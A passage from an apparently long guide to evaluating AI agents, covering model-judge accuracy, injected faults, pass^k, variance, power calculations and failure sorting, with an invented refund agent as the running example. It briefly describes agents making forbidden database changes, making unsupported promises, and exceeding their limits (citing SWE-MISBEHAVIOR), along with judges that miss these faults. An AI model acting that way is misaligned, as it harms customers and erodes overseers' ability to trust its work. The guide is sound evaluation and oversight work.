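| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The headline figure of 56.2% came from a small, old model, and a stronger one did better. But adding the policy made almost no difference to the weaker models and led GPT-5.6 Sol to mark most of the good runs as failures. Im tried only one basic prompt, so better instructions might fix this. A team should still repeat its comparison with the experts whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or evidence.

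The simple rule uses no language model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. This catches every forbidden change, but it doesn't check whether a permitted change was the right one. Of the 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, the rule missed 29, mostly because the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Someone also has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change. For the refund agent, the full check in code is better still.

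### Putting faults into good runs

Finding real failures to label takes time, and experts may miss some. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created failures deliberately instead. A script handled requests at a simulated support desk, always following the correct procedure. Mohammadi then changed one step per run to produce 300 faulty runs of six kinds. In one kind, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The judges graded these runs along with 100 clean ones.

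For four of the six kinds of fault, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the clean original. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault. It couldn't have detected the faults, even where it flagged 76% of the runs, because it was given the same text as for the clean run. It flagged many refunds, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds that the script had handled correctly.

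Mohammadi's measure, *paired discrimination*, removes this illusion:

`paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged`

For the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the score was 0. When the same 14-billion-parameter model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, for a score of 1. In a further experiment, it was given every step but asked only whether the reply was right, and the score fell to 0.69. The judge therefore needed both the steps and the instruction to check them to score 1.

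A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination about 0.

Even the good judge missed most faults of one kind, in which the agent did everything else correctly but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim that it had also cancelled a subscription. Of the four invented sentences, the judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In several of its explanations, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The refund agent's promise of a free lamp was the same kind of fault, so a team should give unsupported promises their own criterion and test that criterion separately.

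Taking a majority vote of three judgements tripled the time and left recall practically unchanged. Voting can only correct mistakes that vary from one judgement to the next. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented sentences, and all three judgements missed 32 of those 42.

These results come from small models and faults much more clear-cut than real ones. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk, a program found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The step-by-step judge flagged only six of those 13, along with four of the other 47. A team can use the same method with any judge. The refund team could take 20 good transcripts and make a faulty copy of each, removing the zip code exchange from some and adding a free lamp to others. A useful judge would pass the originals and fail the copies.

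### Why other studies find high agreement

Several studies report much better judges. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge graded runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks and agreed with a person on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested a judge on 100 runs by agents that operate a phone according to the user's preferences. The judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.94. Judges that passed nearly everything could not have reached kappas this high.

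Part of the difference comes from what the people were asked to do. In *iPrefBench*, they applied the same rubric as the judge, so high agreement shows that the model applies the rubric much as a person would, but not that the rubric covers everything important. Zhang and colleagues compared their check with reviewers who could record any problem they found, and half of the recurring problems lay outside the rubric. A judge could therefore agree closely with people who use its rubric and still miss many of the problems that unrestricted reviewers find.

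The judges also had different evidence. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the judge had the criteria for completing each task and a list of the changes to the database. Im's first judge had neither the correct result nor the policy, and Mohammadi's weakest setup hid the tool calls from the judge.

How well a judge works also depends on the task. A phone agent usually has to complete an action, such as sending a message or booking a ride, and the screenshots show whether it did. In Im's 11 runs with forbidden changes, the agent should have left the data alone. If it makes the change and the customer is satisfied, the transcript looks like good service to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

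*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents stay within their limits, shows more directly how the criterion affects agreement between model judges and annotators, because the same judges applied several criteria. Three annotators labelled 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with them on narrow checks, such as those on file access and exhausted resources, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

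Judging each step in isolation doesn't solve that problem. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge phone agents from complete runs with screenshots. The judge agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs (kappa 0.77). In another version, the judge was given one screenshot at a time, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. The number of criteria wrongly counted as met rose from 79 to 188, and kappa fell to between 0.51 and 0.61. Mohammadi's successful judge also checked individual steps, but with the whole run in view.

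These studies used different judge models, tasks, evidence and criteria, so they can't show how much each difference contributed to the results. They do suggest that a judge is likely to work when it is given specific criteria and the relevant evidence. A team still needs people to read transcripts to find problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

A judge with a moderate error rate can still be good enough to compare agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and language model. The best combination judged 90.9% of runs correctly, and its success rates for 24 agents had a correlation of 0.97 with those based on human labels. The combinations that ranked agents most accurately tended to have high *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall on bad runs and specificity. This is another reason to report both error rates instead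 of plain agreement.

### Separating judge noise from agent noise

When a team repeats a test and gets a different score, the agent or the judge may have behaved differently. To find out which, the team can save the transcripts and have the judge score them again.

*MM-ToolSandBox* reports doing this three times with runs by two agents. The runs stayed the same, so any change in the success rate came from the judge. The table compares the results with the earlier figures for repeating the whole test.

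| Standard deviation of the success rate | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same transcripts, judged again | 0.95 points | 0.79 points |
| New runs, each with a new judgement | 1.21 points | 0.70 points |

The second row contains both kinds of noise. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

`total variance = agent variance + judge variance`

For GPT-5.4, this leaves a variance of 1.21² − 0.95² ≈ 0.56 for the agent and its simulated user, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. On these figures, the judge added slightly more noise than the agent. For Kimi 2.6, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repetitions are too few to separate the two sources of noise exactly, but they show that judge noise wasn't negligible compared with agent noise.

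In *SkillForgeBench*, two runs of the judge disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, and each disagreed with the person on about 3.5%. Because these rates are similar, much of the disagreement with the person could be noise, and averaging several judgements might remove some of it.

Im's first judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time but was often wrong, so averaging its verdicts would have done little to help. A team therefore needs repeated judgements to measure noise and expert labels to measure accuracy. It should also keep its old transcripts. If the provider updates the judge's model, the team can judge last month's transcripts again to check whether a change in the score came from the new judge.

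### Correcting the failure rate

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate how many runs are actually bad. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this estimate in 1978 for medical screening, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to model judges.

The runs that a judge flags consist of the bad runs it catches and the good runs it flags by mistake:

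`flagged = recall × bad + (1 − specificity) × (1 − bad)`

Here `flagged` and `bad` are shares of all runs. Solving for the share of bad runs gives

`bad = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)`

In an invented example, the refund team's judge flags 12% of runs. The expert labels showed that it has a recall of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated share of bad runs is

`(0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.38 ≈ 0.26`

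About 26% of runs are bad, more than twice the share that the judge flagged. If 263 of 1,000 runs are bad, the judge flags 40% of them (105) and 2% of the 737 good runs (15), for a total of 120, or 12%.

The team can't use the correction to find the runs the judge missed, and the corrected estimate depends heavily on the measured error rates. If the 40% recall came from catching four of ten bad runs, catching five would have lowered the estimate to 21%, and catching three would have raised it to 36%. The estimate therefore needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of labelled runs.

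The formula doesn't give a usable estimate when the judge flags nothing. With the same recall and specificity, it would estimate that −5% of runs are bad. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in the batch where their check flagged none of the 100 conversations. They also calculate that if a check like theirs flagged 10% of conversations, between 29% and 56% might be bad. That range is only an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and measured recall per recurring problem instead of per conversation. The formula also fails when recall and specificity add up to about 1, as they do for a judge that flags good and bad runs equally often.

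The correction fails if the labelled runs don't represent the runs that the team wants to correct. Suppose most of the bad runs in the refund team's labelled sample had an obvious fault, such as an angry reply, and the judge caught 80% of them. When runs on customers' real requests are bad, the fault is usually an unsupported promise, and the judge catches only 40% of those. Using 80% as the recall in the formula would give an estimate of 13% bad runs instead of 26%, and the team couldn't detect the error from the calculation alone.

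The labelled sample must also include runs that the judge passed. If experts look only at flagged runs, they can find false alarms but can't tell how many failures the judge missed. A random sample of all runs avoids this, although it may contain few failures. The team can label a larger share of the flagged runs, as long as it weights each label by the number of runs it represents. If it labels 60 of 120 flagged runs and 88 of the 880 others, each flagged label counts for two runs and each of the others for ten.

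## How many runs are enough to compare two versions

In an invented example, the refund team rewrites one line of the agent's instructions, and the agent's success rate rises from 62% to 67%. The repeated runs of coding agents showed that a gain of that size can be luck. The team has to choose a measure of success, work out its margin of error, and decide how many runs would make that margin small enough to compare the two versions.

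### One success, any success, every success

*pass@1* is the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. Each is averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench* to measure how reliably an agent serves customers.

A team doesn't have to run its tasks in groups of three to estimate pass@3. If it has m runs of a task, c of them successful, it can work out what would happen if it drew k of those runs at random. Bjarnason and colleagues give these estimates for a single task:

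`pass@1 = c / m`

`pass@k = 1 − choose(m − c, k) / choose(m, k)`

`pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(m, k)`

Here `choose(a, b)` is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The suite's score is the average over its tasks, and k can't be larger than m.

In an invented example, the refund agent attempts four tasks ten times each. On one task, it succeeds in eight of the ten runs. Three runs can be picked from those ten in 120 ways, and 56 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Every group contains at least one success, because there are only two failures, so pass@3 is 100%.

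| Successes in ten runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 0% |
| Average | 62.5% | 86% | 39% |

Anthropic explains pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and therefore passes three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation is right for a single task, and for a suite in which every task has the same success rate. It underestimates pass^3 for the suite in the table, giving 0.625³, or 24%, instead of 39%, because the successes are concentrated on the easier tasks. An agent that always passes three tasks and always fails a fourth also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 75% rather than 42%.

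The error can be much larger on real benchmarks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with the nano-agent harness had a pass@1 of 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Raising that to the fifth power gives an estimated pass^5 of about 10%, but the measured value was 49.1%.

Cubing each task's success rate before averaging is better but still slightly wrong, and gives 41% for the four tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this method overestimates pass^k on average because it in effect counts the same successful run more than once. They also warn against reading too much into a perfect record. The task with ten successes gets 100% in every column, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

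### Which product needs which measure

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. If a coding agent writes five versions of a fix, pass@5 is the chance that at least one works. A high pass@5 only helps if something, such as a good set of tests, can pick out the working version. For a user who has to take the first answer, pass@1 is the better measure.

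The refund agent can't rely on retries, because a correct second attempt doesn't recover money that the first attempt sent to the wrong customer. The shop can use pass@1 to estimate how many of its next thousand requests will go wrong, if the test tasks resemble those requests. A low pass^k alongside a good pass@1 is a sign that the failures are spread over many kinds of request.

A change to an agent can improve one measure but not another. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. Average success rose in all five, for instance from 48% to 62% in banking support. The overall difference in pass@5 was too small to distinguish from chance, and pass@20 was almost identical, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose more noticeably. The training seems to have made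 the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones. That improvement would matter a lot to a bank, but very little to someone who planned to take the best of 20 attempts.

### The same tasks or new ones

A team may want to know whether it would get a similar score if it ran the same tasks again, or whether the agent would do as well on other tasks of the same kind. The answers to these questions have different margins of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, treats the two questions separately. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, calls performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population they represent *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ clearly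 in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no randomness in the answers. Of 100 true-or-false questions, one model always gets the same 50 right and another always gets the same 52 right. More runs would not change these scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five, so the two extra correct answers are poor evidence that the second model is better.

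For a suite of N tasks with m runs each, the variance of the average score has two parts:

`variance = between / N + within / (N × m)`

*Between-task variance* measures how much true success rates differ across tasks. *Within-task variance* measures how much runs of the same task differ. For a task with success rate p, it is p(1 − p), averaged here over the tasks. If the team cares only about these N tasks, only the `within` part counts, because the tasks' differences in difficulty are fixed. If it wants to generalise to new tasks, both parts count. More runs per task reduce only the `within` part.

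Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs of each, and the agent succeeded 48.25% of the time. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| For the same 20 tasks | 2.0 points | 44% to 52% |
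| For new tasks of the same kind | 7.3 points | 34% to 63% |
| Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks | 2.5 points | 43% to 53% |

The calculation in the last row treats repeated attempts at one task as new evidence about other tasks, which is a common mistake. It makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is for new tasks, and the overstatement grows with every extra run.

A team can calculate both correct versions in a spreadsheet from each task's success rate p:

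`same tasks: standard error = sqrt(Σ p(1 − p) / (m − 1)) / N`

`new tasks: standard error = standard deviation of the p values / sqrt(N)`

For the four invented refund tasks, these formulas give 6.3 points and 17.5 points. The 95% interval for new tasks would run from 28% to 97%, so results on these four tasks tell the team almost nothing about how the agent would do on a fifth. Even that interval is too narrow, because 1.96 assumes many more tasks. The new-task formula also works for pass^3 if the team first estimates pass^3 for each task and uses those values in place of p.

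*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much extra runs reduce the total variance if tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce it by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. Infinitely many runs would reduce it by two thirds, as would tripling the number of tasks and running each once.

New tasks add little information if they are too similar to each other. The lamp task and its variations (a late request, a wrong zip code, an earlier refund) all depend on similar messages and the same policy page, so an agent that misreads the page may fail them all. Miller recommends treating related tasks like these as a cluster when calculating the standard error. For one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error.

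Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose an agent's success rates across tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and at temperature 0 it always passes the tasks it used to pass more than half the time and always fails the others. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples. The total variance with one run per task stays the same, and averaging several runs per task no longer reduces it.

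### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) expresses the split between the two kinds of variance as a single number:

`ICC = between / (between + within)`

The ICC is 1 when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. It is 0 when every task has the same success rate, so all the variation is between runs.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues estimated the ICC from 64 runs per question. They used GAIA, which requires web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Both models in the table could search the web.

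| Questions | GPT-4o success | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results came from differences between runs of the same question, so a single run is weak evidence of whether the model can answer a particular question at that level.

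Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that a developer replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This is a poor rule because the agent most developers would prefer can have the lower ICC. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half has an ICC of 1.

The FRAMES results show the same problem. GPT-5 had higher accuracy than GPT-4o but a lower ICC. Based on the published figures, its within-task variance was higher, at about 0.09 compared with 0.06. But most of the drop in ICC came from the between-task variance, which was half as large as GPT-4o's. GPT-5's success rates were more similar across tasks, as one would expect if the model had improved on the hard questions. A team that wants to know how consistent its agent is should report the within-task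 variance itself.

The ICC is more useful for planning. A team that has a fixed number of runs and wants to generalise to new tasks will get the smallest variance by using as many tasks as possible, with few runs of each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, spreading the runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than concentrating them on ten. The advantage shrinks when the ICC is low. A team also has good reasons to run each task more than once, since a good task may take hours to write, pass^k needs at least k runs of each task, and the team can't tell from one run per task how much of the variation comes from the runs.

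The study recommends 8 to 16 runs per task to estimate the ICC of easier questions, and at least 32 for complex reasoning. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of this drop probably comes from the formula, which counts noise in each task's average as a real difference between tasks. Subtracting `within / m` from the between-task estimate corrects for this, so fewer runs may be enough.

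The paper also gives a formula for confidence intervals that treats every run as independent. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, that formula would give a margin of 1.4 points. The reported margin is 8.7 points, which matches the calculation by task, and that calculation is the one to copy.

### Calculating the number of runs

A *power calculation* gives the number of runs a team needs for a good chance of detecting a gain of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues use a version for checking whether a difference would repeat on the same tasks.

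Suppose the team runs the whole suite n times with each version. Let σ be the standard deviation of the suite's score across repetitions with the same version, and let δ be the new version's true gain over the old one. The calculation has four steps.

1. The average of n repetitions has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ × sqrt(2/n).
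2. The team will call a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the versions are equally good, this happens by chance 5% of the time.
3. If there is a true gain of δ, the team wants an 80% chance of detecting it. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the average. So δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.
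4. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × sqrt(2/n) and solving for n gives

`n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²`

The median σ in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. To detect a gain of 2 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so each version needs nine runs of the suite. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples n to 35.3, so each version needs 36 runs.

Their table gives the number for the smallest, median and largest σ they observed.

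| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A stricter standard requires more runs. With σ at 1.5 points and a gain of 2 points, reducing the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 1% raises the number of runs per version from 9 to 14. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% instead raises it from 9 to 15. The table entries of one or two runs also assume that the team already knows σ. A team with a new suite first has to measure σ by running the unchanged old version several times.

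These figures come from a suite of 500 tasks, and most teams have far fewer. If an invented refund suite has 50 tasks with similar run-to-run variation, its σ is larger by a factor of sqrt(500/50), or about 3.16, which makes it 4.7 points. To detect a gain of 5 points, the team needs

`n = 2 × 7.84 × 4.74² / 5² = 14.1`

or 15 runs of the suite for each version. That is 1,500 attempts by the agent in total. A 2-point gain would need 89 runs per version, but a 20-point gain would need only one, which is why a small suite is enough early in development.

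Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4,500 attempts per version, whether the team runs 500 tasks nine times each or 50 tasks 89 times each. The larger suite is still better because its result is a more reliable guide to performance on tasks outside the suite.

### Comparing the versions task by task

Both versions should attempt the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. The team can then subtract the old success rate from the new one for each task and calculate the standard error from these differences. Statisticians call this a *paired comparison*.

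In an invented example, a new version of the refund agent attempts the same four tasks as before.

| Task | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| Broken lamp | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| Late request | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| Gift card | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | +12.5 |

If the team treated the two averages as results from unrelated tests, the standard error of the gain would be 25 points, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others. But the gift card task is hard for both versions, so its difficulty cancels out when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. The four differences have a standard deviation of 22 points, and dividing by sqrt(4) gives a standard error of 11. This is less than half the earlier figure and requires no extra runs, though the gain of 12.5 points is still unproven.

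Wang calculated how large a difference between two typical models must be to count as significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate averages, many answers per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers per problem | 2 to 4 points |

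The combination works well because pairing removes most of the difference in difficulty between tasks, and most of the rest is noise between runs, which averaging can reduce. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained differently from the same checkpoint, the part of the standard error due to the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the part due to run noise. Extra runs therefore help more when a team compares two similar versions than when it estimates a single score.

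They still have a limit, because a change may help on some tasks and hurt on others. The limit depends on how much the gain itself varies:

`variance of the gain = variation in true gain / N + run noise / (N × m)`

In an invented example, the refund team runs each version 15 times on each of 50 tasks, the number of runs it got from the power calculation, and measures a gain of 5 points. The true gain varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the average gain on these 50 tasks is 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the improvement on them is real. For new tasks, the interval is −1.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero. Even with unlimited runs of the same 50 tasks, the margin of error for new tasks would be about 5.5 points. The team has to write more tasks to show that customers with other requests would benefit.

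If the team has only one pass or fail per task, it can use *McNemar's test*, which ignores the tasks where both versions had the same result. If only the new version passed a tasks and only the old version passed b tasks, the test statistic is

`(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)`

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that in the invented suite of 50 tasks, eight pass only with the new version and two only with the old one. The score has risen by 12 points, but the statistic is (6 − 1)² / 10 = 2.5, which is not enough. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the test to reliability by counting a task as passed only if every repeated run succeeded. This shows whether a change made more tasks dependable.

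The differences on individual tasks are worth reading even when the average is clearly better. When Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen on 104 banking tasks, the success rate rose on 69, fell on 28 and stayed the same on seven. Of these changes, 46 were individually significant, whereas chance alone would produce about five in 104 comparisons. A bank would want to know whether the success rate fell significantly on any task that moves money.

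### Testing many versions and keeping the best

All of these calculations assume that the team compares two versions it chose in advance. Teams more often try many small changes and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*, because picking the highest score favors versions that had lucky runs.

Suppose the refund team tries ten rewordings of the instructions, none of which makes any difference, and runs the 50-task suite once for each. With a σ of 4.7 points, the best of the ten will score about 7 points above its true success rate on average, and the team would wrongly conclude that the rewording had helped.

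Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top scores on public leaderboards are inflated. On a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, where two leaders tied at 79.2%, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. On the airline tasks of *τ²-bench*, with only 50 tasks and seven models, correcting for inflation lowered the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9%. They estimated that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

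They tested their correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.4 points on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.7 points. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, because it takes each model's recorded answers as given, so luck between runs adds further error.

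The problem grows when selection repeats over many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops in which a language model proposes changes and a program keeps the better versions. After 19 rounds, the loop's own scores overstated its progress by an average of 10.8 points when it selected on 16 test items, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that scores were consistently too high when developers tuned a system and reported the winner's score on the same data.

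A team that picks the best of several versions should choose the winner on one set of results and measure it on another. Running the winner and the old version again on the same tasks removes any advantage the winner got from lucky runs, and it takes fewer runs than the first comparison because only two versions are left. But the winner may also suit those particular tasks, so the team should keep some tasks aside and use them only for the final comparison. If it tests on them after every change, their results will gradually influence which version it picks.

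### When runs cost too much

Fifteen runs of a suite may be affordable for a refund agent, whose tasks take a few tool calls. But *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. A team in that position should turn the power calculation around and ask what it can detect with the runs it can afford:

`detectable gain = 2.8 × σ × sqrt(2/n)`

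For the invented 50-task suite, the answers are sobering.

| Runs of the suite per version | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 points |
| 2 | 13 points |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 15 | 5 points |

If the team can do only two runs and expects a gain of 3 points, the test can't show whether the new version is better, though it may still detect a large decline. The team could also test several small changes together, but it wouldn't learn which ones helped.

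Some comparisons don't need new runs. A team can often use saved transcripts to test a new rule for when the agent should stop, just as it can regrade them. The old and new rules then share the same random variation because they are applied to the same runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculates how much this reduces the number of tasks needed to compare coding agents. With two runs per task, applying different stopping rules to the same recorded runs required 56 or 139 tasks to detect a 2-point change, while comparing two agents with separate runs required 1,184. The method doesn't work for a new instruction or tool description, which would change what the agent does from the start.

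The team can also stop early once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes ending the runs on a task when the estimate is precise enough and spending the rest of the budget where uncertainty remains. The team needs to fix the stopping rule in advance. If it checks the result after every run and stops as soon as the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, it will wrongly report a difference between equally good versions much more than 5% of the time, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to pass the threshold.

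*EarlyEval* (2026) cuts the cost of each run by stopping the agent partway through and predicting the result from what it has done so far. The prediction can be wrong, so the team would have to check it against completed runs, as it would check a model judge. Stopping early is a bad fit for the refund agent because its most serious mistake may be the last tool call. The paper also describes methods that pick a small set of representative tasks from a large benchmark. These methods help when someone else has already run many models on the full benchmark, which is rarely true of a company's own suite.

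Spreading runs evenly across tasks is wasteful if the purpose is to find dangerous failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a method that favours tasks where a failure is likely and would do more harm, such as an irreversible payment. The test replayed 824 recorded runs of airline tasks from *τ-bench*. With only 50 runs, the method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that perfect knowledge would have found, compared with 25% for an even spread. The failure rate among those 50 runs doesn't estimate the agent's overall failure rate, because the method favours risky tasks. A team that can do only a few runs could reserve some for this search and divide the rest evenly to compare its two versions.

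## Reading transcripts and sorting the failures

The refund team knows from its 67% success rate how often its agent fails, but not why. To find out, people have to read transcripts, note what went wrong in each, and sort the notes into categories they can count. They can also check the graders this way. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample every week and ask whether each failure seems fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why.

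The method is *grounded theory*, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed in 1967. Researchers build their categories from the material they collect instead of starting with a theory and looking for cases that fit. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied it to systems of several agents that work together by exchanging messages. Six experts read 150 transcripts using *open coding*, labelling whatever seemed important without a prepared list. They aimed for *saturation*, the point at which new transcripts stop producing new kinds of failure.

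A team with one agent can follow the same steps.

1. Draw a random sample of runs, including some that passed.
2. In each transcript, note the first thing that went wrong, in plain words.
3. Group similar notes.
4. Give each group a name and a definition.
5. Have a second reader apply the definitions without seeing the first reader's labels.
6. Measure how often the two agree, and revise the definitions that caused trouble.
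7. Count the cases in each category.

### How many transcripts to read

If a failure affects a share p of runs, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains at least one case is

`chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

For a failure that affects 3% of runs, 99 transcripts give a chance of 1 − 0.97^99, or about 95%.

| Share of runs affected | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of one case |
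|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single case is little to base a definition on. The team would need to read 208 transcripts to have the same chance of finding three cases of the 3% failure. Reading transcripts is a poor way to find failures that affect one run in a thousand, however harmful they are. The formula also assumes independent runs, so 99 attempts at the same ten tasks are less likely to reveal a failure than 99 different requests.

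Reading only failed runs finds some problems much faster. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's runs fail, and swapped digits in the order number cause 30% of those failures. Reading nine failed transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once. But this works only for problems the grader catches. If the agent promises a free lamp and the grader checks only the database, the run passes and nobody reads it. A sensible compromise is to read most of the failures and a random sample of the passes, and to account for the different sampling rates when counting problems.

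The people reading transcripts shouldn't pick the ones that look interesting. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings of agent failure, took 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks in an order computed from the runs' ID numbers, so a run's content couldn't affect whether it was selected.

### The first error and the last one

In an invented run, a customer writes, "The kettle in order 7316 arrived cracked. Please refund it." The agent takes nine steps.

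1. It calls `get_policy` and learns that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, once the customer has given the zip code on the order.
2. It calls `find_order` with the number 7361. The result shows a kettle, delivered 12 days ago, with zip code 30309.
3. It asks for the zip code. The customer answers 60614.
4. It writes that this doesn't match the order and asks the customer to check. The customer answers 60614 again.
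5. It asks whether the customer has moved. The customer gives an old zip code, 60622.
6. It looks up order 7361 again and gets the same result.
7. It reads the policy on identity checks, which forbids a refund when the zip code doesn't match.
8. It asks whether someone else placed the order. The customer says no.
9. It ends with "I'm sorry, but I can't refund this order because I couldn't confirm your identity."

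The agent swapped two digits of the order number at step 2, but the failure only becomes visible at step 9, where it refuses a valid claim. Most of what it did after the swap was reasonable for the order it had in front of it. A reader who noted only the refusal would probably write "identity check too strict", and the team might then relax the check. That would make the agent less safe without stopping it from mixing up order numbers.

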